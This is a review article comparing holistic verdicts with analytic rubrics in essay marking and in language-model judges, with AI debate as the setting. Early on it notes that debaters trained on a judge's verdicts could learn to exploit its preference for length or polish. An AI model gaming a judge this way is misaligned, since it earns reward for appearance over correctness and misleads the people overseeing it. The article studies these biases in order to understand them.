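# Analytic rubrics and holistic verdicts in judging competing arguments

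## Overall verdicts, scored criteria and the problem of rhetoric

A judge can choose between two arguments by giving a holistic verdict or by using an analytic rubric. A holistic verdict is one overall judgment, either a single score for each argument or just the choice of a winner, made without scoring separate criteria. An analytic rubric is a list of criteria that the judge scores one at a time, with a stated rule for combining the scores. Teachers have marked essays both ways for about a century. AI developers now face the same choice because they use language models to grade what other language models write.

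Whether they give an overall verdict or score separate criteria, judges respond to surface features of presentation such as length, fluency, formatting, a confident tone and correct spelling. These can make a weak argument look strong. Supporters of rubrics hope that judges who have to score the evidence and the logic separately will be less swayed by these features, but a good impression may raise the separate scores too.

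### Debate between AI systems

The doubt matters a lot for AI debate, a method that researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018 for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller language model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The method rests on the hope that the judge can recognise a flaw an opponent has pointed out more easily than work out the answer alone.

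Developers can use the verdict simply as an answer, or as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. When the verdict is a reward, the judge's weaknesses affect what the model learns. If the judge favours long speeches, debaters learn to make them, whether or not longer speeches are more likely to be right. An essay marker with the same weakness treats some students unfairly, but students mostly never discover the weakness, whereas a model trained on many thousands of verdicts has many chances to learn to exploit it.

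### What makes a verdict holistic

A verdict can be holistic even when the judge follows a written guide. Holistic essay readers have often used a guide that describes the sort of text each mark deserves, or "anchor papers", which are sample essays that represent the marks. *Evaluation*, an article on holistic marking, describes a procedure in which readers match each new paper to the nearest description or sample. They then give it one mark, without calculating that mark from separate scores for the qualities in the guide. A language-model judge also gives a holistic verdict if its instructions list accuracy, relevance and clarity but call for a single score out of ten. An experiment that compares judging "with a rubric" and "without" may therefore be comparing two holistic verdicts.

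In their history of essay marking, *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, Haswell and Elliot (2019) reserve the term "holistic scoring" for a single mark on a whole essay that comes from at least two independent readings. Researchers on language models no longer require a second reader. In a survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a rubric holistic if it yields one overall judgment, analytic if it scores several dimensions independently, and atomic if every criterion is a proposition that the judge marks true or false. Most people would call an atomic rubric a checklist, which is a kind of analytic rubric.

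Chen and colleagues also define a rubric as having criteria that divide into mutually independent units. This is a reasonable requirement for the criteria, but the halo effect, in which a general impression pulls separate scores towards one another, gives some reason to expect that a judge's scores on them will not be independent.

Judges can also either score each text on its own and pick the one with the higher score, which is called pointwise judging, or compare the two texts directly, which is called pairwise judging. Either approach works with an analytic rubric or a holistic verdict. For example, a pairwise judge with an analytic rubric might decide which side has better evidence and which side answers objections better, then combine those decisions to pick a winner. Pairwise judging suits debate because much of what each side writes is a reply to the other, but a judge can still score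 the sides separately.

### A century of essay marking

The rivalry between the two methods grew out of a complaint that examination markers disagreed. Huot recounts in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study* that researchers had called essay tests unreliable as early as 1912. For decades, the main aim of research was to get readers to give the same essay the same mark.

The early British trials, which Haswell and Elliot summarise, did not settle whether impression or analytic marking worked better. Around 1934 Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes had ten experienced teachers mark seventy-five children's essays by impression on a hundred-point scale. They then marked another seventy-five, of similar quality, with separate weighted scores for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. The impression marks had the wider range, and the teachers were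 more lenient when they marked analytically. A few years later B. M. D. Cast compared twelve teachers' marks on forty compositions and found that analytic marking distinguished best between the candidates, though general impression did almost as well. Stephen Wiseman, who ran the school-selection examination in Devon, preferred impression because he had often found that analytic marking failed to rank the obviously best essay first.

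In 1966 James Britton and colleagues reported that the pooled impressions of three markers were more reliable than the marks of two examiners working analytically. Some of that advantage may have come from the third marker, since pooling more markers' judgments raises reliability under any method.

In the United States, the College Board, which runs university entrance tests, had dropped the essay in 1941. Examiners feared disagreement between readers, and *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) showed how widely readers could disagree. In the study, 53 readers from six fields, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, graded 300 papers by college freshmen by their own standards, using nine possible grades. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between readers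 was .31, which means that one reader's grades typically accounted for about a tenth of the variation in another's.

Diederich and colleagues then looked for patterns in the disagreement with factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many correlations to a few underlying dimensions. They found five "schools of thought" among the readers, and named the corresponding factors ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. This work led to the Diederich scale of 1966, in which a marker scores eight criteria from one to five, then weights the scores and adds them up. The scale was popular with researchers for more than two decades, although Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, argues that Diederich meant it to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences, rather than to grade papers. Haswell and Elliot, however, take the same data as support for a single overall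 score, because the agreement that the named factors left unexplained lay mostly along one dimension.

Holistic scoring spread into mass testing because it was fast. When the College Board brought back a short essay in December 1963, 145 readers got through about 80,000 scripts in a week, according to *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964). Each script was read twice and the two scores were added, so readers averaged about 1,100 judgments each. By 1980 at least 24 American states were testing school writing, most of them holistically. In *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types*, Carr (2000) considers practicality the best argument that advocates of holistic scoring had, since analytic scales take longer to use and cost more. Critics objected that readers skimmed and let their first impressions decide the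 mark, as Gardiner (2004) reports in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*.

### The return of the rubric

Researchers who evaluate language models have gone through the same argument in a few years. According to Chen and colleagues, early evaluations relied largely on overall scores and simple preferences between answers. These gave little insight into why an answer had done well, and from about 2023 researchers began to spell out criteria. In one large example, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with AI systems, or nearly ten per conversation. Developers have since begun to use rubric scores as training rewards as well as measurements.

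Essay examiners had to pay for every extra minute of a reader's time, but a language-model judge can apply one more criterion for very little money. Good criteria are still expensive when experts write them, and Chen and colleagues give that expense as the direct motive for having models write the criteria instead. None of these methods was designed for debate. The physicians who wrote a rubric for a medical conversation could list what a good answer to a patient should contain because they knew what that was. A debate judge often does not know which answer is right, which is the reason for holding the debate.

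### Agreement and accuracy

Most of the history above concerns reliability, which *Multiple Views of L1 Writing Score Reliability* (Brown, 2007) defines as the degree to which scores are consistent. US professional standards for testing, discussed by Shepard (2016), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Roughly speaking, judges who agree are reliable, but their scores are not valid for a given purpose if they agree on the wrong thing.

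Two judges who always choose the longer speech will agree every time, so their verdicts are perfectly reliable but worthless as a guide to which side is correct. Huot writes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity, and adds that testing specialists devised holistic scoring specifically to make independent readers agree. Researchers have not always distinguished reliability from validity. Wiseman, for example, thought the consistency of the Devon markers was arguably as much a measure of validity as of reliability.

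Rubrics can have this problem too. In theory, combining several separate scores should make the total more consistent, as adding questions does for a test, though Carr notes that holistic scales can be nearly as consistent in practice. But the more consistent total may also measure something different. When Carr compared the two kinds of scale in an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles, changing the scale changed the meaning of the composition score so much that total scores might no longer be comparable.

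Validity depends on use, so applying findings about essays to debates requires care. Spelling belonged on Hartog and Rhodes's list because the examination was meant to measure command of written English, but it has no bearing on who is right in a debate about a matter of fact. Essay research can show how human judges score, but it cannot settle what a debate judge ought to take into account.

Presentation can legitimately improve a verdict by making an argument easier to assess. Numbering the steps of a proof makes a false step easier to find, and a claim in plain words is easier to check than a vague one. Rhetorical sway is the part of a judgment that surface features cause and the merits of the argument do not justify. It can hurt a side as well as help it, as when a judge marks down a sound argument for its clumsy English. In practice, legitimate help is often hard to separate from rhetorical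 sway, because the same feature can help a judge check a claim and also tempt the judge to skip the check.

### Is 2,021 prime?

A small invented debate shows the difficulty. The question is whether 2,021 is a prime number, divisible only by 1 and itself. Side A divides 2,021 by each of the thirteen primes from 2 to 41 in order, gives the remainder each time, and concludes that 2,021 is prime. Side B writes only that 43 × 47 = 2,021, which proves that it is not prime.

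B is right, and a judge can confirm it with one multiplication. A's thirteen divisions are also correct, but A stopped one prime too early. A number that is not prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 2,021 is just under 45, so A still had to try 43. A's tidy layout helps a careful judge see where the list ends. A hurried judge may instead be swayed by the presentation and take the tidiness as a sign that the list is complete.

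Suppose a hurried judge who would have given A the win in a holistic verdict has to fill in an analytic rubric instead. A's orderly page may then sway the judge less. An item on whether each side has established its answer could lead the judge to multiply 43 by 47, and after that the page's orderliness would count for little.

Using a rubric may leave the overall verdict unchanged. A judge who already thinks one side has made the better case can give that side high marks for accuracy, reasoning and clarity, so that all three scores reflect the original verdict.

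A rubric may instead move the preference for length into the criteria. If one criterion is thoroughness, a judge who applies it exactly as written gives A full marks and B almost none. The weights can have the same effect. If thoroughness and organization make up most of the total, a judge may give A nothing for correctness and still have to declare A the winner. If that verdict is also a training reward, the next debaters have a reason to write out more divisions.

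## How length and polish enter an overall verdict

Longer essays usually get higher overall marks. *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed research on how the length of a written answer relates to its score. Most of the studies it reviewed found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70, according to *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so word count alone could account for between a quarter and a half of the differences in marks.

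Presentation also affects the overall grades that classroom teachers give. Fleckenstein and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of length and teachers' grades, and longer texts got higher grades in both. One study also found that spelling mistakes affected grades, and the other found that handwriting did.

### The SAT essay

The dispute over what these correlations mean became public in 2005, when the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, its university admission test. Two readers each gave the essay a single holistic mark of up to six. Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complained in *New SAT*, an article in the Los Angeles Times, that the test "encourages wordiness". Perelman had looked at marked samples the College Board had published, and could guess their marks from their length even from across a room. According to figures repeated in the Columbia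 Journalism Review, the shortest samples, of about 100 words, got a one and the longest, of about 400 words, got a six. Perelman reckoned that anyone who graded by length without reading would be right over 90% of the time.

In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, the College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw then checked the claim on 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the test. They found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score, so length explained 39% of the variance. That is a strong relationship, but much weaker than the near-perfect match Perelman described. The difference may come from the samples, since Perelman's included the essays that the College Board used to train its readers, and examiners probably pick training essays that clearly illustrate each mark.

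Essays that reached a second page averaged 7.4 on the combined twelve-point scale, and those that did not averaged 5.3. Word count explained most of this gap, but after Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for it, the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5. Large handwriting can push an essay onto a second page without improving its argument, so the remaining gap may mean that readers respond to how long an essay looks, although the two groups of writers could also have differed in other ways.

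Kobrin and colleagues replied to Perelman that a writer needs some space to develop a point of view, and that the instructions told readers to reward this development. They also pointed out that shorter essays could do well. One of 220 words received an eleven, and one of 329 words received a perfect twelve.

### Length as a fair sign and as a bias

Neither side denied that longer essays tend to get higher marks. If the College Board researchers are right, length is a fair sign of quality, because a student with more reasons and examples needs more words to set them out. Even a reader who cares only about reasons and examples will then tend to give longer essays higher marks. If Perelman is right, readers reward length itself, which makes it a source of bias. The same reader may do both, but only rewarding length itself is rhetorical sway.

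A correlation between length and marks cannot separate the two explanations because both predict it. Powers recommended both correlational studies and experiments. A researcher can measure the writers' ability separately and check whether length still predicts marks among equally able writers, or change a text's length without changing its merit. Kobrin and colleagues suggested such an experiment, with essays on the same topic that used the same examples and differed only in length.

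In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman later compared results from several tests and found that length accounted for 40–60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. Perelman blames the artificial task of writing quickly about an unfamiliar subject.

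These figures are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the bias explanation, in which readers reward length whatever the task. They fit the fair-sign explanation quite well, since the number of words a student writes in 25 minutes reflects how readily that student finds things to say, while almost anyone can fill the space in three days. But longer assignments usually come with a word limit, as Perelman notes, and when essays are similar in length, length can explain little of the difference in their scores, so readers could be just as biased in both settings.

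### Holding ability and quality constant

Fleckenstein and colleagues tried both approaches Powers had recommended. Their first study used 2,389 essays by students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to write in English on whether a teacher's rapport with students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Trained raters gave each essay an overall score from zero to five. The researchers estimated each student's English proficiency from school grades, reading and listening tests, and the student's own view of their writing. More proficient students wrote somewhat longer essays, with a correlation of 0.36.

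Proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability explained 38% of the variance in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. The increase is consistent with raters being biased towards length, but also with longer essays having merits that the proficiency measure missed. Reading and listening tests are a poor measure of whether a student can build an argument, and a student who can may well need more words to do it.

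The second study was an experiment in which 84 trainee teachers each rated nine essays from a pool of 45, using the same holistic guide as the expert raters. The researchers chose the essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same expert scores. If the expert scores measured quality correctly, any effect of length on the trainees' ratings would be bias. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11, the medium ones 2.78 and the long ones 2.70, which is the opposite of what earlier research would suggest.

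The trainees may have been biased against long essays, or the experts may have been biased in favour of them. Suppose the experts added half a mark to every long essay and took half a mark off every short one. If a long essay and a short essay both scored three, the long one would deserve 2.5 and the short one 3.5. A fair reader would put the short essay a full mark ahead, and anyone who treated the expert scores as correct would conclude that this reader was biased against long essays.

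Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it implausible that beginners were less biased than highly trained raters. Two earlier studies in their own literature review give some reason for doubt, since both found a slightly stronger link between length and scores among experienced raters than among novices. The trainees' ratings complicate both readings. The gap was widest among essays the experts had scored two, where the trainees gave short essays an average of 2.33 and long ones 1.49. They showed no reliable preference among essays the experts had scored three. If the experts had added a fixed bonus for length, the gap would have been similar at every level. The researchers suggest that trainees see foreign-language writing mainly as a matter of avoiding mistakes, and a long, weak essay has room for more of them.

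The sample of essays was also atypical. Of the 1,308 essays in the pool, only 15 long ones had a score of two and only 22 short ones had a score of four. More seriously, the only measure of an essay's quality was another reader's opinion. Debates about questions with known answers are easier to study because a researcher can check whether the winning side was right.

### A language model marks essays

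Essay length relates differently to language models' scores than to human scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested several openly available models on three large sets of essays that people had already marked. It compared how strongly word count correlated with the human scores and with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the model that agreed best with the human markers.

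| Essay set | Writers | Human scoring | Correlation of length with human scores | Correlation of length with model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | US students in grades 6–10 | One overall score | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | Learners of English as a foreign language | Three criteria | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | English language learners | Six criteria | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On the holistic set, the model's scores correlated with essay length much less than the human scores did (0.47 against 0.71). Kucia and colleagues take this to mean that the model kept to the content of the scoring guide and avoided the human habit of confusing length with quality. They may be right, but some of the drop could come from inconsistent marking, since random scores would not correlate with length. The model agreed only moderately with the human markers, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement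 and 0 is chance. If the longer essays in this set really were better, some of the drop could also come from the model failing to recognize their quality.

The correlation between essay length and human scores falls from 0.71 with one overall score to 0.18 with six criteria. This does not show that scoring by criteria reduces the influence of length, because no essay was in more than one set and the sets differ in many other ways. The American students wrote persuasive essays based on source texts, and their markers used a six-point scale. The other two sets contain work by people still learning English, scored from one to five in half-point steps. Five of the six ELLIPSE criteria concern the form of the language, such as grammar and vocabulary, and a long essay has no obvious advantage on those. A narrower range of lengths cannot explain the low ELLIPSE correlation, because essay lengths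 varied more in that set than in the other two.

The model's correlations were also lower on the two analytic sets than on the holistic one, but the drop was much smaller. A controlled test would have the same markers score the same essays both analytically and holistically.

### Longer answers and language-model judges

Most research on length bias in language-model judges concerns answers to users' questions rather than essays. When researchers used GPT-4 as a judge in 2023 and 2024, it tended to favour longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026). In 2024 the maintainers of AlpacaEval, an automated ranking of chatbots, introduced a "length-controlled" win rate, a statistical estimate of how often a chatbot would win if length played no part. LMArena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers, added length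 and formatting to its ranking model the same year.

These corrections helped keep wordy chatbots from climbing the rankings, but they did not settle whether length is a fair sign of quality or a source of bias. They remove the part of a preference that correlates with length, so they can take away credit that a longer answer has earned. Length is also hard to separate from other features. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 votes in a French chatbot arena, found that longer answers tended to have more lists and bold text, and that many features' individual associations with winning overlapped.

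More recent measurements disagree about how much length still matters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, which would make length bias almost negligible. But the researchers used only one set of instructions and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, and they warn against applying the result more widely.

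*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and the people 60.2%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the gap grew to 9.1 percentage points. The human figure is a useful baseline because longer answers are sometimes better. But the gap does not directly measure bias, since people may have their own bias towards length and the judges may have noticed merits in the longer answers that people missed.

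In medicine the association is stronger. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that doubling the length of an answer to a medical question was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a language-model judge's ranking. This held when the researchers compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge and controlled for which model wrote each answer. Doubling the length was also associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher, so using a rubric did not by itself remove the association. Longer medical answers may contain more that a patient needs to know.

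### Padding an answer on purpose

A language model can rewrite a text at twice the length in seconds, which makes the experiment Kobrin and colleagues wanted much easier to run. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding new facts. A fair judge should rate the short and long versions of each answer as tied. Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the long version minus the share in which it chose the short one, so 0 means no overall preference and 1 means the long version always won.

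Llama 3.3-70B (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) favoured the longer, padded version. GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version (−0.12). In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models therefore rewarded length whether it added content or only padding. A study of unaltered answers would have mixed these two effects.

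Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik also showed the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same scale, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for every judge except GPT-4o. Two annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but the wide gap suggests that readability does not explain most of the judges' preference.

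Prose style can also matter. In an analysis of 120 short stories, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that a language-model judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (the correlation between sentence length and score was −0.70). Surface features like this were more widely related to the judge's scores than to human preferences. Short sentences may suit a story, so this is weaker evidence of bias than Soumik's matched pairs.

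### When the longer answer is wrong

The most useful tests for debate pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, because a judge who picks the wrong answer for its presentation has clearly made a mistake. RM-Bench does this, with plainer and more elaborate versions of both answers. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, used it to test judges current in late 2026. GPT-5.6 with its reasoning switched off was right 88.4% of the time overall, but lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. The loss ranged from 8.7 to 19.2 points across the ordinary language models tested, and reached 33.1 points among "decision models", which return a probability in one step without writing anything. These tests use single answers to a question, whereas in a debate the other side can point out that an elaborate answer is wrong.

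Letting a model reason before it gives a verdict seems to help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took pairs with a verifiable right answer, had another model pad the wrong one, and measured how consistent a small model, Qwen 3 4B, remained in its verdicts. Consistency was 73.86% without reasoning and 83.48% with it. On a harder set of chatbot answers, it rose from 59.45% to 71.89%, so padding still affected many verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that Google designed to reason before answering, had one of the strongest preferences for padding in Soumik's experiment. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, Gemini's preference for markdown fell from 0.76 to 0.60, but none of the methods in the study reliably reduced the preference for length in every model.

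Some newer systems are biased toward short answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers for use in training, so a bias toward length can teach the trained model to write more. Each reward model chose between a right and a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, one concise and the other verbose. An older reward model, DeBERTa, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the right answer was the verbose one, but only 49.5% of the time when it was the concise one. For a newer model from AllenAI, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%. A judge with a bias toward short answers would mark down a debater whose proof needed many steps, and would be more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was short.

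## Why human raters' separate scores repeat one impression

A rubric can limit the effect of spelling or length only if raters keep that effect within the right criteria. A reader who dislikes an essay's spelling should lower the mark for mechanics but not the mark for evidence. In practice, human raters' scores on different criteria usually rise and fall together, often so closely that they add little information to a single overall mark.

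The psychologist Edward Thorndike named one cause of this, the halo effect, in 1920. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) quotes Thorndike's remark that raters were "suffusing ratings of special features with a halo" that belonged to the whole person. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, repeats Thorndike's figures for one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, in which intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Intelligence and physique are unlikely to be so closely related, so the judge's general opinion of each cadet had probably affected all the ratings. The effect had already appeared in judgments of writing in a 1907 study by Wells, which found that ratings of American authors' separate literary qualities tended to follow the authors' general merit, according to *Effects of rating criteria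 order on the halo effect* (Kim, 2020).

Scores can also correlate because the qualities themselves go together. Students who read a lot tend to have both a larger vocabulary and better grammar, and a fair rater would give them high marks for both. The correlation between two sets of scores therefore depends on the real link between the qualities, on any halo, which usually raises it, and on random marking errors, which lower it. Researchers have tried to measure the halo by working out the real link and seeing how much correlation is left, but as Lai and colleagues point out, good measures of the real link are hard to get.

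Kim describes three explanations for the halo effect that Fisicaro and Lance set out in 1990. A rater may form a general impression and let it affect every score, or may let one striking quality affect the scores for the others. The rater may also be unable to tell two criteria apart, perhaps because their descriptions are vague. Clearer descriptions could solve the last problem, but it is less obvious how they would help a rater who understands the criteria and simply likes the essay.

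### Length and the six TOEFL scores

In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008) examined 930 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for people applying to foreign universities. Candidates had 30 minutes to write. Half wrote about whether history and literature matter more than science and mathematics, and half about young children who spend a lot of time on sport. Each essay already had a holistic score, the average of two readers' marks. New raters then scored the essays on development, organization, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and mechanics.

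The six scores correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.89, and with the holistic score at 0.72 to 0.90. The scores also rose with essay length, which correlated with the holistic score at 0.89 on one topic and 0.90 on the other, and with development at 0.88 on both. Length correlated even with the mechanics score, at 0.60 and 0.67, although a longer essay has more room for mistakes.

Lee and colleagues calculated partial correlations to find out how much of the agreement between criteria essay length could account for. For development and organization, this means predicting each essay's two scores from its length alone, then correlating the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The result measures how strongly better development goes with better organization among essays of the same length.

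If two scores correlate at *a* with each other, and at *b* and *c* with length, their partial correlation controlling for length is (*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)). On the first topic, development and organization correlated at 0.84 with each other and at 0.88 and 0.80 with length, which gives about 0.48. Lee and colleagues also allowed for a curved relationship, in which an extra hundred words might matter more in a short essay than in a long one, and this lowered the figure to 0.39. The correlations for most other pairs fell at least as much.

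| Pair of scores | History topic: before | History topic: length removed | Sport topic: before | Sport topic: length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic and development | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Development and organization | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Development and vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Development and mechanics | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Organization and grammar | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
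| Sentence variety and grammar | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the high correlations were largely due to the effect of length on both kinds of scoring. Since length may partly reflect skill, removing its effect from the scores may also remove some real merit. Two features of the study also raised the original correlations. The researchers told raters to give any essay under about 90 words the lowest score on every criterion, so those scores agreed regardless of what the raters thought of the essay. They also chose more than half the essays to cover the full range of marks, and a sample with many very weak and very strong essays produces higher correlations than a typical one.

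Of the 930 essays, 112 did get scores uneven enough for the researchers' statistical test to detect. On the history topic, 14 long essays, averaging 371 words, got 5.3 out of 6 for development but only 2.6 out of 5 for mechanics. Another 18, averaging 131 words, got 2.9 for development and 3.9 for mechanics. The holistic readers seem to have cared little about mechanics, since they gave the long, careless essays an average of 5.2 and the short, correct ones 2.8.

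For most of the essays, one group of raters scored development and organization while another scored the four language criteria, so the raters who scored an essay's development could not carry that judgment over to its vocabulary score. Development and vocabulary scores still correlated at more than 0.8.

The study also shows little sign that raters' personal likes and dislikes spread across the criteria they did score. If they had, a rater who scored an essay higher than the second rater did on vocabulary would also have tended to score it higher on mechanics. Lee and colleagues estimated that raters' disagreements were correlated in this way only for sentence variety and grammar. Most of the correlation between scores on different criteria came from something that different raters responded to in much the same way.

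### One criterion per rater

Lai and colleagues at the testing company Pearson designed a more direct test, using 2,000 essays by seventh-grade students and four criteria: development of ideas, organization, voice, and conventions. Four groups of 40 raters scored one criterion each, and a fifth group scored all four. For every essay, the researchers picked two raters at random from each group and added their scores. An essay's four scores therefore came from eight different people in the single-criterion groups, but from the same two people in the fifth group.

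| Pair of criteria | Separate raters for each criterion | Same raters for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organization and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Organization and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Every correlation between criteria was higher, by 0.12 to 0.17, when the same people scored all four. That is good evidence of a halo effect within individual raters, although Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, and those who scored all four criteria were older on average. But most of the correlation remained when separate raters scored the criteria, with an average of 0.54 compared with 0.67 for shared raters.

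Lai and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that divides each score into a part due to the criterion, a part due to the scoring method, and random error. The method part, or "method factor", is whatever all four scores produced by one method have in common, regardless of the criterion. A halo among raters who scored everything should appear in this factor. The factor should have been very small for the single-criterion groups, because nobody in them scored more than one criterion.

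The method factor's variance was about twice that of a typical criterion in the single-criterion groups, and four to six times as large in the group that scored all four criteria. The two method factors correlated at 0.91, so an essay that did well on every criterion with raters who scored all four nearly always did so with eight people who had each scored one.

Those eight people could not have carried an impression from one of their own scores to another. The 0.91 suggests that each reacted to the whole essay while scoring one part of it, and that they mostly reacted alike. Lai and colleagues call the result "somewhat odd" and offer only the tentative explanation that several people's scores for the same text are never fully independent. The result could also reflect general writing skill, since a good writer deserves high marks from everyone. The model cannot easily separate real all-round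 skill from an impression that every reader shares.

An older experiment makes it more plausible that one impression shapes the separate scores. *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) describes a 1966 study in which Scannell and Marshall told graders to judge essays on content alone, but mistakes in spelling, grammar and punctuation still lowered the grades.

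Giving each criterion to a different debate judge might therefore remove only the smaller part of the problem. If a confident delivery impresses all the judges, the one scoring evidence and the one scoring logic may both favour the confident side, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

Raters found some criteria easier to separate than others. When Lai and colleagues looked only at scores from separate raters and allowed for random error, organization and voice correlated at 0.99, so the raters were treating them as almost the same quality. The researchers conclude that readers can distinguish at most two qualities, conventions and everything else. Mechanics was also the most distinct of the six TOEFL criteria. Essay raters can apparently keep correctness of language somewhat separate, but in a debate about a matter of fact, it would be more useful to separate evidence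 from reasoning, or either from a persuasive style.

### A polished essay that missed the question

Correlations cannot show whether a halo makes raters prefer the wrong text. To test this, Rezaei and Lovorn wrote two essays in reply to a question about the history and effects of economic globalization. The first was polished but described globalization only in general terms and cited no sources. The second answered every part of the question and cited its sources, but the researchers had added 20 mistakes in spelling, grammar and structure.

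Education students, most of whom were also fairly new teachers, and business students each graded one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave 25 points each for organization, synthesis of the argument and understanding of globalization, 15 for support and citation of sources, and only 10 for mechanics. It should have helped the essay with correct content, since that essay's 20 mechanical errors could lose it little more than the 10 points for mechanics.

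| Graders | Essay | Average without rubric | Average with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | Polished, missed the question | 79.55 | 68.00 |
| Education students | Correct, full of errors | 72.78 | 58.50 |
| Business students | Polished, missed the question | 67.83 | 58.38 |
| Business students | Correct, full of errors | 73.10 | 59.19 |

With the rubric, the polished essay's lead among education students grew from 6.8 points to 9.5, and the correct essay's lead among business students shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8. All the averages fell. The correct essay's average dropped about 14 points in both groups, while the polished essay's dropped 11.6 points among education students and 9.5 among business students.

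The graders also disagreed more when they used the rubric. In three of the four groups, the standard deviation of the grades rose from about 10 points to between 14 and 15. Rezaei and Lovorn had expected the opposite, and knew of no earlier study in which a rubric made grading less reliable.

The scores on individual criteria look very much like a halo effect. The polished essay averaged 8.65 out of 15 for support and citation, although it contained no citations. The correct essay, which had them, averaged only 9.29. The polished essay failed to answer the question, yet it outscored the correct essay by 18.15 to 16.05 on the criterion that covered this failure. When Rezaei and Lovorn asked graders to justify low marks for the correct essay, several replied that the student had not bothered to check the spelling and so deserved a poor grade.

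Some graders may also have given citation marks for the essay's general backing for its claims, since the question did not ask for citations and the criterion covered "support" as well. That could explain a few points, but hardly an average of more than half marks.

These figures by criterion are also less trustworthy than the group averages. They come from 287 graders of the polished essay, but the two groups that graded it with the rubric had only 156 members in total. The highest recorded citation mark is 22, although the maximum possible was 15. The polished essay's average total is 68.2 in one set of figures and works out to about 62.8 in the other. The correct essay averages 58.8 in both, so it trails the polished essay by about nine points or about four, depending on which set is used.

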